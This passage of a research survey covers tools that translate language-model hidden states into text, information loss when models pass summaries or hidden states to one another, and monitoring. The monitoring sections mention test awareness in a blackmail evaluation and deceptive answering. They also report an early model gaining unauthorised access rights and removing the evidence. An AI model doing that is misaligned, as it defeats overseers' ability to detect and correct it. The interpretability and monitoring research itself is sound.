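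The blackmail test also shows that the measure can miss awareness. The model openly mentioned a test in more of the transcripts than the NLA flagged. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and the mention may take up only a sentence. But the descriptions failed to mention a test even at tokens right next to such a sentence. An unflagged transcript is therefore poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

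An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question could prompt it to draw a conclusion it had not reached while responding, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly. The verbalizer receives one hidden state at a time, so it has less information for making new inferences, though it could still make some.

### Facts about authors that a small model cannot name

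Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions contain information that a model cannot give when asked. They used 849 English essays by native speakers of nine languages, 996 prose excerpts written between 1700 and 1920, and 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups. They removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer.

Qwen3-8B then had to name the writer's native language, the period of the excerpt or the blogger's age group. It read either the document or only NLA descriptions of its own hidden states at four to eight random positions, with eight descriptions for each position. The model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for nearly all of the 32 wordings of each question.

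The verbalizer never saw the documents, so anything it conveyed about a particular author came from the hidden states. Qwen3-8B's states therefore contain clues to an author's background that its direct answers leave out, which is a codification loss as measured with this verbalizer. The comparison doesn't show whether the model is unable to state these facts or just not used to guessing them. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that an assistant has probably not been trained to report. A few solved examples in the prompt might narrow the gap, as they did for the smallest OLMo 2 model on rare facts. A fairer baseline would also train a copy of Qwen3-8B to describe authors from the text, since the verbalizer was trained for hundreds of rounds to write descriptions.

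When Claude Opus 4.8 read the same documents, it was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions, so the text already contained clues that a better reader could use. An auditor of a small model may therefore learn more by giving the transcript to a larger model than by translating the small model's hidden states. An auditor of one of the most capable models doesn't have that option, because no stronger model is available to read the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing note that these particular tests would not work on a model like Opus 4.8, which can already report the attributes, so the evidence from Qwen3-8B doesn't show how much descriptions would add for such a model.

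### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even a description that draws on nothing except the hidden state may be wrong about what the state does. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLA training cannot rule this out:

1. Training rewards a description according to how close the rebuilt vector comes to the original.
2. To rebuild the vector, the reconstructor needs to know which hidden state the description refers to, but not what that state does in the model.
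3. A description can combine words that identify the state with a claim about its role. The claim earns credit only for where its wording moves the rebuilt vector.
4. A false claim about the role can move the vector to much the same place as a true one.

They conclude that an accurate reconstruction shows that a description identifies the right state, but does not test any claim about the state's role. Their example is a description of a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the vector. If so, the description would score about as well if the claim about bad news were removed, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

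Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found internal features that seemed to represent Texas and replaced them with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way, so the experiment could have failed in a way that a reconstruction score cannot.

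The argument shows that false claims about a state's role can earn full credit, but not how often they do. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, suggests that training selects only weakly for plausible content. They trained two NLAs on the same model, one starting from plausible descriptions and one from implausible ones. The two explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judging model rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Plausibility isn't the same as truth, but if reconstruction strongly favoured true claims, the second NLA should have lost more of its implausible ones.

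In the steering experiments, editing the descriptions ("rabbit" to "mouse", "rewarded" to "penalized") changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. This seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, because the change would be surprising if the words only labelled a state.

Šekrst and Geld accept the results but reply that an edited word simply points the reconstructor to a different region of the space of hidden states. The evidence that the region matters comes from the change in the model's output. A word that picked out the same region but misdescribed its role would have had an equally high reconstruction score. They also point out that, in the reward experiment, the changed output does not show that the state is a belief.

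Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by means other than reconstruction. They do not claim that reconstruction verifies explanations, which is the claim the rejoinder refutes. Šekrst and Geld's more serious objection is that these other checks are unavailable where people most want to use the tool, because nobody knows the true beliefs or aims of a model suspected of deception.

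Steering still offers a partial check in such cases, and Šekrst and Geld propose using it routinely. A researcher would edit the claim about a state's role and see whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction gives no support for the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose listing claims about a state's role separately from the words that identify it, and reporting how often the NLA's checkable claims are false.

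### True descriptions against near copies

Denamganaï turned the distinction between identifying and explaining into a measurement, using Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test gives each candidate description *c* of a hidden state h a score,

score(*c*) = cos(ĥ(*c*), h),

where ĥ(*c*) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from the candidate. This favours the NLA, because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the real hidden state, which a human reader would not have.

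For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's description of the hidden state with eight descriptions of hidden states from other conversations. The original description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model rewrite the originals to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping at least 96% of the wording. The originals scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 35 conversations). The 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

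The rivals still identified the right hidden state from among all 40 conversations about 95% of the time, the same as the originals. Changing two or four claims instead of one left the result between 56% and 64%. Swapping single words without deliberately changing a claim gave results between 48% and 51%. The reconstructor may therefore respond weakly to false claims, but the difference is small and uncertain.

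The test assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support most of this NLA's claims. If a claim was already false before it was edited, both candidates are wrong, and the original should win only about half the time. If this were so in half of the comparisons, and the reconstructor preferred the true claim in 70% of the rest, the overall result would be 60%. The measured figure could therefore understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones.

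This possibility would not reassure a person reading the descriptions, because it would mean that many of the originals were also false. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it, so it doesn't measure how well the NLA does on claims about what the model plans or intends. Denamganaï considers claims about the input the easier case because they can be checked against a text, but accepts that the reconstructor might do better or worse on claims about plans and intentions.

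### Predicting what a different prompt would do

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the supposed cause is missing. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with misleading hints. Longer training and new recipes brought no improvement on this test. They compared 438 wrong answers that Qwen3-8B gave only when the hint was present with 438 that it gave either way, matching the two groups for difficulty. They kept a question only if the model answered consistently in at least four of five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 then read a description of the hidden state at the misleading mark, along with 48 labelled descriptions from other questions, and estimated the probability that the hint had caused the error.

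Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar-looking test, in which a judge decides from a description whether the symbol in a set of questions marks right or wrong answers. A reader can work that out from the questions, but can't tell from the text whether the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer, because that depends on how the model would have answered without the hint.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a much broader test of this kind. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, mostly on prompts from real users, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30,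 so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it shifted the rate by 15 or less. Even the false claims were plausible, because the investigating model had selected those edits to test. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline, it had only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also query an NLA, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about hidden states) or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. One NLA query could cover 32 token positions.

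None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions, and when the researchers changed the number of queries. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. The predicting model did take the tools' output into account. The output sometimes helped, for instance by revealing that the target had memorised an association, but at other times it was misleading or left out what mattered, which offset the gains.

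The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, its descriptions included the causal link between them for only 0.6%. This is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since naming the topics helps to identify the state, while a correct account of cause and effect earns no separate reward.

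Another explanation is that the hidden states don't contain the information, because answering one prompt doesn't require computing how the model would answer another that it never received. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues' result to support this explanation of their own flat hint scores. A probe trained on the same labelled cases could help decide between the two explanations. If it predicted the effect of an edit better than a reader of the transcript could, the states would contain information that the descriptions leave out.

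Comparing the CHIVE experiments with the Haiku 3.5 audit, where the NLA did help, suggests where descriptions are most useful. The key fact in the audit was a hidden influence from training that the conversations did not state. In the CHIVE experiments, the predicting model could see the whole prompt and was good at judging which parts might matter. Denamganaï states the general rule that an observer with both the transcript and the hidden states can outperform a reader of the transcript only on questions that the transcript does not settle. An NLA that adds nothing on one set of questions may therefore still help with another.

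### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic already uses descriptions for this second kind of question. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain access rights it did not have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The removal is visible in the record of the model's actions, but a reconstruction score cannot support a claim about the motive.

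Compute limits how much of a transcript an NLA can cover, because the verbalizer has to write a separate description for each hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which positions to describe and may miss a brief sign of trouble, as in the blackmail test.

Demand for tools that translate hidden states into text is growing because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on its models in production, but Lindsey does not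 consider the tools reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

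## How much a receiving model recovers from a text message

An NLA needs two specially trained models, but models that work together usually communicate in ordinary text. In an AI research assistant, for example, several small models may read web pages while a larger one writes a report from their summaries. The quality of the report is a practical measure of what the summaries convey, but it also depends on how well the larger model identifies and uses the relevant information.

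### Comparing a summary with other documents

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, tested pairs of models. One model, the summarizer, read a long document and a question, and wrote down the information needed to answer it, under instructions not to answer it directly. A second model, the reader, answered the question from the summary alone. The documents included patient records, company reports and scientific papers.

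The reader's accuracy shows how well the pair works, but a wrong answer could be the fault of either model. He and colleagues therefore also estimated the mutual information between the document, *X*, and the summary, *Z*, which doesn't involve the reader:

I(*X*; *Z*) = average of log₂ [p(*z* | *x*) / p(*z*)].

Here p(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the summarizer writes the summary *z* after reading the document *x*. The denominator, p(*z*), is the probability of the same summary when nobody knows which document the model has read. Calculating it exactly would mean averaging p(*z* | *x*) over every possible document, so He and colleagues averaged over a sample of *N* documents instead:

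p(*z*) ≈ [p(*z* | *x*₁) + … + p(*z* | *x*_N)] / *N*.

In the main experiments, they used 20 documents and 20 summaries of each.

An invented case with two documents shows the calculation. Suppose a summary has a probability of 0.08 given its own document and 0.02 given the other. The average is 0.05, so the summary carries

log₂(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.68 bits

out of a possible 1 bit. If the other document made the summary just as likely, it would carry nothing. If the other document could never lead to this summary, the average would be 0.04 and the summary would carry the full bit.

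The estimate also reflects how much the summary helps someone guess which of the two documents it came from. Before seeing the summary, they should give the right document a probability of 0.5. After seeing it, they should raise that to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8, and 0.8/0.5 is the same ratio of 1.6. With *N* documents, the starting probability is 1/*N* and the final one cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed *N*. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log₂ *N*, which is 4.3 bits for 20 documents.

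A summary can bring the estimate close to its ceiling of 4.3 bits even if it leaves out everything the question is about, because a detail that appears in only one of the 20 documents, such as a date of birth, can identify the source almost with certainty. NLA descriptions could also identify their source while making false claims about it. On the company reports, the estimates had already levelled off for summarizers with three billion parameters. He and colleagues saw this levelling off mainly in collections of very different documents, where a summary's source is easy to identify.

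The estimate also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The smallest summarizers sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues usually took the probabilities from a model of seven or eight billion parameters from another family. Changing this model moved all the estimates up or down by a similar amount. Comparisons between summarizers are therefore more reliable than the estimate in bits for any one summarizer.

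*SUMONE* (2026) measures a summary by hiding part of the original text and testing whether a model can rebuild it from the summary and the remaining text. This avoids the comparison with other documents and makes the score reflect specific content, though the score also depends on which part the experimenter hides and how well the model can guess it without the summary.

### Better summaries or a better reader

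He and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the summarizer than on the reader. On the patient records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 summarizer with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by about 60% in relative terms. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with a 405-billion-parameter one raised it by no more than 12%, and by no more than 1% on the company reports.

However, the two comparisons start from different points. A 70-billion-parameter reader already understands most short summaries, while a 1.5-billion-parameter summarizer often misses the relevant passage in a long record. Accuracy also improved clearly when the reader grew from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion. The result therefore applies to readers that are already competent, which cannot recover a fact missing from the summary even when they are made larger.

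Summaries of the patient records from the best summarizers led to accuracy four percentage points higher than GPT-4o achieved with the full records. The summaries made the information easier to use, which is another case of a negative loss.

The larger summarizer also wrote summaries that were 4.6 times shorter than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and carried 5.5 times as many bits per token. Each summary therefore carried only an estimated 20% more information in total (5.5 / 4.6 ≈ 1.2), so most of the gain per token came from brevity. Because of the ceiling, the true difference in total information may be larger. Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length of the summaries but had little effect on accuracy or on the estimated information.

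He and colleagues present mutual information as a way to predict how well a pair of models will perform. Their strongest result is a correlation of −0.84 between estimated mutual information and perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the right answer a lower probability. This result comes from factual questions about web pages, with summarizers from the Llama family. For accuracy, they fitted curves in which errors fall as bits per token rise. Each family had only three sizes of summarizer and each curve had three adjustable constants, so a good fit is weak evidence. Larger summarizers might also improve both mutual information and performance for separate reasons.

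If models from the same family shared a codebook, as Kogut and Zander thought people in the same firm do, a model should do better with summaries written by its own family. He et al. found no such advantage in tests with Qwen2.5 and Llama models, at least for summaries in plain English.

### What goes wrong in a summary

He and colleagues sorted the summarizers' errors into three kinds of nearly equal size:

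| Error in the summary | Share of errors | Example from the patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a wrong answer | 36.3% | Dates a patient's first heart disease to 1995 instead of 1989 |
| Contains no answer | 33.3% | Describes a hospital stay in 2020 when the question is about a heart procedure in 1995 |
| Leaves out necessary details | 30.4% | Reports "multiple metastases" without naming the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone |

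Mutual information does not distinguish well between summaries with these errors and good ones. The summary with the wrong date also mentions a kidney transplant biopsy and its detailed findings, which would make its source easy to recognise among 20 patients. The summary could therefore get a high estimate while leading the reader to a wrong answer.

A more basic limit is that the estimate concerns the document, not the summarizer's hidden states. When a summary omits the heart procedure, the summarizer may have represented the procedure and left it out, or may never have picked it out from a long list of earlier diagnoses. Only the first would be a codification loss. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to train a probe to detect the procedure in the summarizer's hidden states, then compare the result with what the reader recovers. The estimate also misses anything the summarizer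 worked out that was not in the document, such as its uncertainty about a date.

### When exchanging probabilities loses the answer

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses tasks designed to make the cause of a communication failure easier to find. Several agents, each a model with its own role in a team, hold different parts of the evidence for a yes/no question. Communication can fail because the message format cannot carry the necessary information, because the sender leaves it out, or because the receiver does not use it. Chu and Shen generated every case from known probabilities, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the best possible prediction from any set of evidence and measure how far the models fell short.

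Their simplest example concerns the format. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. Both types are equally likely in each case, and the question is whether they match. Whichever type the first agent sees, the chance of a match is 50%, so 50% is the correct probability for it to report. The same is true of the second agent. Anyone who receives only these two reports still has one full bit of uncertainty:

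loss = H(*Y* | reports) − H(*Y* | evidence) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the agents had sent the connector types instead of probabilities, the receiver could have determined the answer. The probabilities gave it no information about the answer, even though both agents were honest and perfectly calibrated.

Probabilities can be enough when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the true answer. In another task, three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. Each reads its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time, and all three see the result of the same inspection, which in some cases is right 75% of the time. Suppose the inspection and two of the sensors indicate a fault, and the third sensor does not. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand, the inspection raises the odds of a fault to 3 to 1. A sensor that indicates a fault multiplies those odds by 7/3, and one that does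 not multiplies them by 3/7, so the agents report odds of 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7.

Multiplying these odds gives 63 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and leaves 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. Someone with all the raw readings would calculate the same probability. With this correction, the reports from both main models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, led to the right probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

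A fuller version of the connector task added requirements for capacity and operating temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying specifications was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the 16 errors came from the format alone. In another task with nine levels of calculated loss, the loss Chu and Shen observed for the 27-billion-parameter model was always within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss. The smaller model's loss was further from the calculated values because the model misjudged some probabilities and sometimes gave invalid answers.

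### Choosing what to send

In a third task, one agent has a manual that lists whether a machine needs service for each of 16 or 64 error codes. The other agent knows which code has appeared. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it needs roughly one bit per code to be sure of covering the right one. If it receives the code first, the exchange is much shorter. With 64 codes, six bits identify the code and one more gives the answer.

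Chu and Shen limited each exchange to 64 tokens and ran 100 cases:

| How the agent with the manual chose entries | Correct, 9 billion | Correct, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, without knowing the code | 74 | 74 |
| Model's own choice, without knowing the code | 66 | 69 |
| Model's own choice, after receiving the code | 100 | 100 |

The fixed rule sent seven entries, which included the right one in 29 of the 100 cases. In the other cases, the final model had to guess. When the models chose what to send, they sent fewer entries than would fit, so the right one arrived in only 10 cases for the smaller model and 19 for the larger.

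Asking first helped only because the entries took up so much space. When software packed the whole manual into a compact encoding, even 64 entries and the question fit into 33 tokens, and a single message did as well as an exchange, with all 50 sampled cases correct. Asking first also requires the models to follow the procedure. The small model Gemma-4-E4B left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than the fixed rule, with 35 correct answers to the rule's 37. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the error code and the matching entry arrived.

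In a similar experiment on patient records, He et al. let a large reader model send follow-up questions to a small summarizer model. A second round increased the estimated information about the record, but a third added nothing.

### Using what arrives

A receiving model can answer incorrectly even when the message contains everything it needs. Chu and Shen extended the manual to 1,024 codes and sent all of it in compact form, together with the code in question. The 27-billion-parameter model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When they gave it the same messages but let it reason for up to 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, it answered all 25 correctly. Although there were only three errors, the rerun makes it fairly clear that they came from too little computation by the receiver, not from missing information.

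The same failure occurs in more realistic work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes models that take over unfinished tasks from other models. Even when the handoff message correctly records that an operation is complete, the receiving model may perform it again. Checking only the message would not reveal this failure.

A sender can select the right topic and use a suitable format but still misread its source and misstate a fact. Chu and Shen's design excludes this important cause of failure, because agents chose which facts to send but software copied the values into the messages. In He and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers in the summary were the most common kind of error.

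### Passing a text along a chain

Small losses can add up when each model's output becomes the next model's input. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They passed the article through a chain of 100 steps, asking Gemini 3.0 Flash at each step to share the "important parts" with the next AI agent, and repeated the whole chain 100 times.

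On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at about nine. Names and places tended to survive, while survey percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared quickly. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader recovered almost nothing. In a separate experiment, people rated texts that had been through such chains as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. Readers may therefore become more confident in a claim even as the text loses the evidence and caveats they need to judge it.

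The figures come from one article and one model. The instruction also encouraged omissions, so a model that drops the percentage of undecided residents has arguably followed it. Chains with instructions to preserve everything are a better test of whether loss is unavoidable.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news story about a lorry driver fined after his load fell on a car became a story about a small car that received compensation after an explosion. When Llama-3.1-8B translated news articles, factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. When the researchers combined two or more languages and models in the same chain, the original text supported only 5–8% of the claims in the new version after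 ten rounds.

Long chains can also erase the differences between texts. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps and measured the texts' length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = *a* + *s* × initial value.

Suppose that, for length, *a* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.2 (invented numbers). A text of 1,500 characters then ends at 700, and one of 250 ends at 450. The difference shrinks from 1,250 characters to 250, so the original length is much harder to infer from the final one. Running the chain repeatedly would bring both texts towards *a*/(1 − *s*), or 500 characters. Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and 1 − *s* its strength. Attractors were weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing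 its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. These properties describe style more than facts, but the result shows that a chain's effect depends heavily on the task.

### Instructions, models and formats that reduce the loss

The models in the translation chains had seven to nine billion parameters. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found much smaller losses with a stronger model. Zeng generated short work briefs, each containing 12 facts such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and passed them through six models in a row. Each model had to restate the whole brief in one of five formats, such as free prose or JSON, a format with labelled fields. After six steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, compared with between 61% and 82% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

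With a single instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly, Zeng prevented any measurable loss of facts in the strong model's messages, which were also 26% shorter than in JSON. Asking the model to analyse the brief at each step before passing it on made the messages longer but had little effect on how many facts were preserved.

The format mattered more for the weak model. In prose, with the instruction to copy exactly, it kept 96% of the facts at the first step and 82% after the sixth. In JSON it kept only 80% at the first step but lost five more points over the rest of the chain, perhaps because each fact had a fixed place. Prose was ahead after six steps. Zeng estimates that JSON would overtake it after nine or ten, but did not run chains that long.

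Faithful copying also preserves errors. Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one after the third step of the weak model's chains, and the wrong name was still present at the end of 83–100% of them, depending on the format. The other facts did not become noticeably less accurate. Nothing in the briefs contradicted the wrong name, so the experiment does not show whether a model would correct a mistake that conflicted with other information.

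Other experiments also suggest that instructions affect how much of a message survives. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a rerun of an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted faster. Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter translation instructions preserved more facts.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose its most probable words, also helped. At a temperature near zero, the translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling. The stability makes sense because a model that always translates the same text the same way will stop changing it once a round trip returns the same text.

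### Summaries of unfinished work

In all these chains, the first text already contained the facts, but agents on a long task often have to pass on something they are still working out. Yibo Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. Each game's rules fit into a 300-character note. The weakest of six models reached the goal in 95.8% of its attempts with such a note from the game's designer, and in 0.6% without one.

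Liu compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and received only a 300-character note from the agent before. All six models learned less in the chain. By the end, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four games, and it had lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history.

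Further versions of the chain showed where the loss arose. Agents that received the complete record of earlier games did as well as the single agent, so the change of agent did not cause the loss. In another version, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could first read the records of all the earlier games. This recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, and helped the stronger models most. That figure may be too high, because the games were picked for their large losses, some of which will have been partly bad luck. But the content of the notes also supports the result. Notes that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote from the full record stated 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% for notes based on the previous note and one game.

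Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries, not from the 300-character limit. Instructions to the writers to record their evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured list of open questions made little difference. Longer notes did help, because they preserved raw observations for a later agent to interpret.

Little of this is codification loss. If a rule becomes apparent only after several games, an agent that has seen one game and a short note has probably not worked it out. Its hidden states then don't contain the rule either, so better wording cannot supply it. Liu's remedy is to write each summary from the original record, which requires keeping that record.

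## Sending hidden states instead of text

Agents can also communicate without text through latent communication, in which software copies the sender's hidden states into the receiver's computation. This suggests a way to measure codification loss, the information lost when a model puts its hidden states into words. If a receiver answers more accurately with the hidden states than with the sender's written message, the difference in accuracy might reflect that loss.

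That conclusion follows only if the receiver improves because of the information in the vectors. Several experiments from 2026 show that it can improve for other reasons.

### Three kinds of vectors

Liu's survey *Beyond Tokens* ranks the common kinds of vectors by how much of the sender's computation they preserve. Probability-weighted word vectors preserve the least. Instead of picking one token, the sender in an early method called CIPHER averages the embeddings of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 and "no" 0.18, the receiver gets

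0.82 × embedding of "yes" + 0.18 × embedding of "no".

This vector contains a trace of the sender's uncertainty.

Hidden states preserve more information than text because they also contain intermediate results that never affect the next word. A system can insert them at a middle layer of the receiving model or at its input, in place of word embeddings. States inserted at the input must first be adjusted. Peng and colleagues found that the final hidden states of Qwen3-4B had about 140 times the magnitude of its input embeddings. Their method, StateBridge, rotates the states towards the embeddings of the words the sending model wrote, then scales them down to a normal magnitude.

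Of the hidden states a model can send, the key-value cache carries the most information. For each token, every attention block stores a key, which helps determine how much weight later tokens give that token, and a value, which holds the information they receive from it. With the sender's cache, the receiver can attend to the sender's tokens at every layer, almost as if it had processed them itself. The two models need caches of the same shape, or a trained converter between them.

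### Early gains over text

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, passed a single hidden state from one model to another. They paused the receiver at layer 26, replaced the vector at its last token with the sender's vector from the same layer, and let the receiver continue. The sender generates no text and runs only some of its layers, in a single pass, so the method used less than a quarter of the compute that communicating in text required.

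In one test, two copies of a Llama model had different prompts. One copy, the sender, received a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the other, the receiver, had to name the country Alice was in.

| Accuracy on 100 prompts | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0% | 2% |
| Written message | 69% | 77% |
| Hidden state | 78% | 83% |
| One model with both prompts | 84% | 86% |

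The receiver could not have inferred Alice's location on its own, so the hidden state must have carried information about it. For the smaller model, sending the hidden state closed nine points of the 15-point gap between the written message and a single model given both prompts. But if the sender had copied its sentence into the message, the receiver would have had everything in both prompts. The written message therefore fell short because of what the sender wrote, not because text could not carry the information.

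The paper's headline gain of up to 27.0% comes from another test, in which a three-billion-parameter Llama model sent a hidden state to an eight-billion-parameter one. Both models saw the same 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The text baseline was a debate in which each model revised its answer after reading the other's. On formal logic, accuracy was 37% with the debate and 47% with the hidden state, a relative gain of 27%. The larger model scored 42% alone, so half of the ten-point difference exists because the debate lowered its accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was higher with the debate, at 75% compared with 64%. With only 100 questions per benchmark, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

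Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sent a longer message. Their system, Interlat, has one model write a plan and passes on the final-layer hidden state behind each word. The researchers trained the receiver and a small adapter to use these vectors. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and these are the success rates with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver:

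| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from the plan | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Written plan in place of the hidden states | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Model fine-tuned on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Model fine-tuned without plans | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Hidden states from another task's plan | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The advantage of sending hidden states depends on the text baseline. On familiar tasks, sending hidden states scored six points higher than sending text in their place, but only three points higher than a model fine-tuned on written plans. On new tasks, it scored half a point higher than the fine-tuned model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned model did better overall (38.4% against 36.9%), though hidden states did slightly better on the hardest problems.

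Sending hidden states from another task's plan lowered success by nine points on familiar tasks, so the receiver used their content. This test is not fully independent, because training had rewarded the receiver for responding differently to matching and mismatched messages.

### Connecting different models

One model can usually make little use of another's vectors, because the two have learned different directions for the same things. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects Qwen3-8B to the smaller Qwen3-4B without training either model, relying on the vocabulary the two share.

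The sender reasons by feeding weighted mixtures of token embeddings back into itself instead of writing text. Its message to the receiver has two parts for each of the last 400 or so steps. The first lists the candidate tokens and their weights, which the receiver uses to build the same mixture from its own embeddings. The second describes a hidden state from one of the sender's later layers. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in that layer, and moving the hidden state along it makes the model more likely to produce that token. The software measures the hidden state along these directions and sends the 32 highest scores with their tokens. The receiver looks up its own directions for those tokens, builds a vector with similar scores and adds it to its own hidden state.

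This method scored higher than text on all seven benchmarks, by 1.3 to 8.6 points. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, where the receiver scored 39.9% alone, 46.0% with a written plan and 54.6% with the vectors. However, the text sender wrote a plan, while the other sender could reason for up to 32,768 steps, so the two messages came from different computations. When the vector sender ran for the same number of steps but used another method's rule for feeding vectors back, accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems, fell from 94.8% to 89.0%, below the 93.2% reached with text.

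Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, used the same two models, whose caches happen to have the same shape, and blended the caches directly:

blended cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache.

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the smaller model scored 78.0% alone and 86.6% with an equal blend, above the larger model's 85.0%. With a one-sentence hint from the larger model, it scored 83.8%. When the smaller model was the sender, the hint beat the blend on all four benchmarks, even though Khare reported the blend at the best θ for each benchmark. A one-sentence hint is also a weak test of what text can convey.

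### Other reasons for a gain

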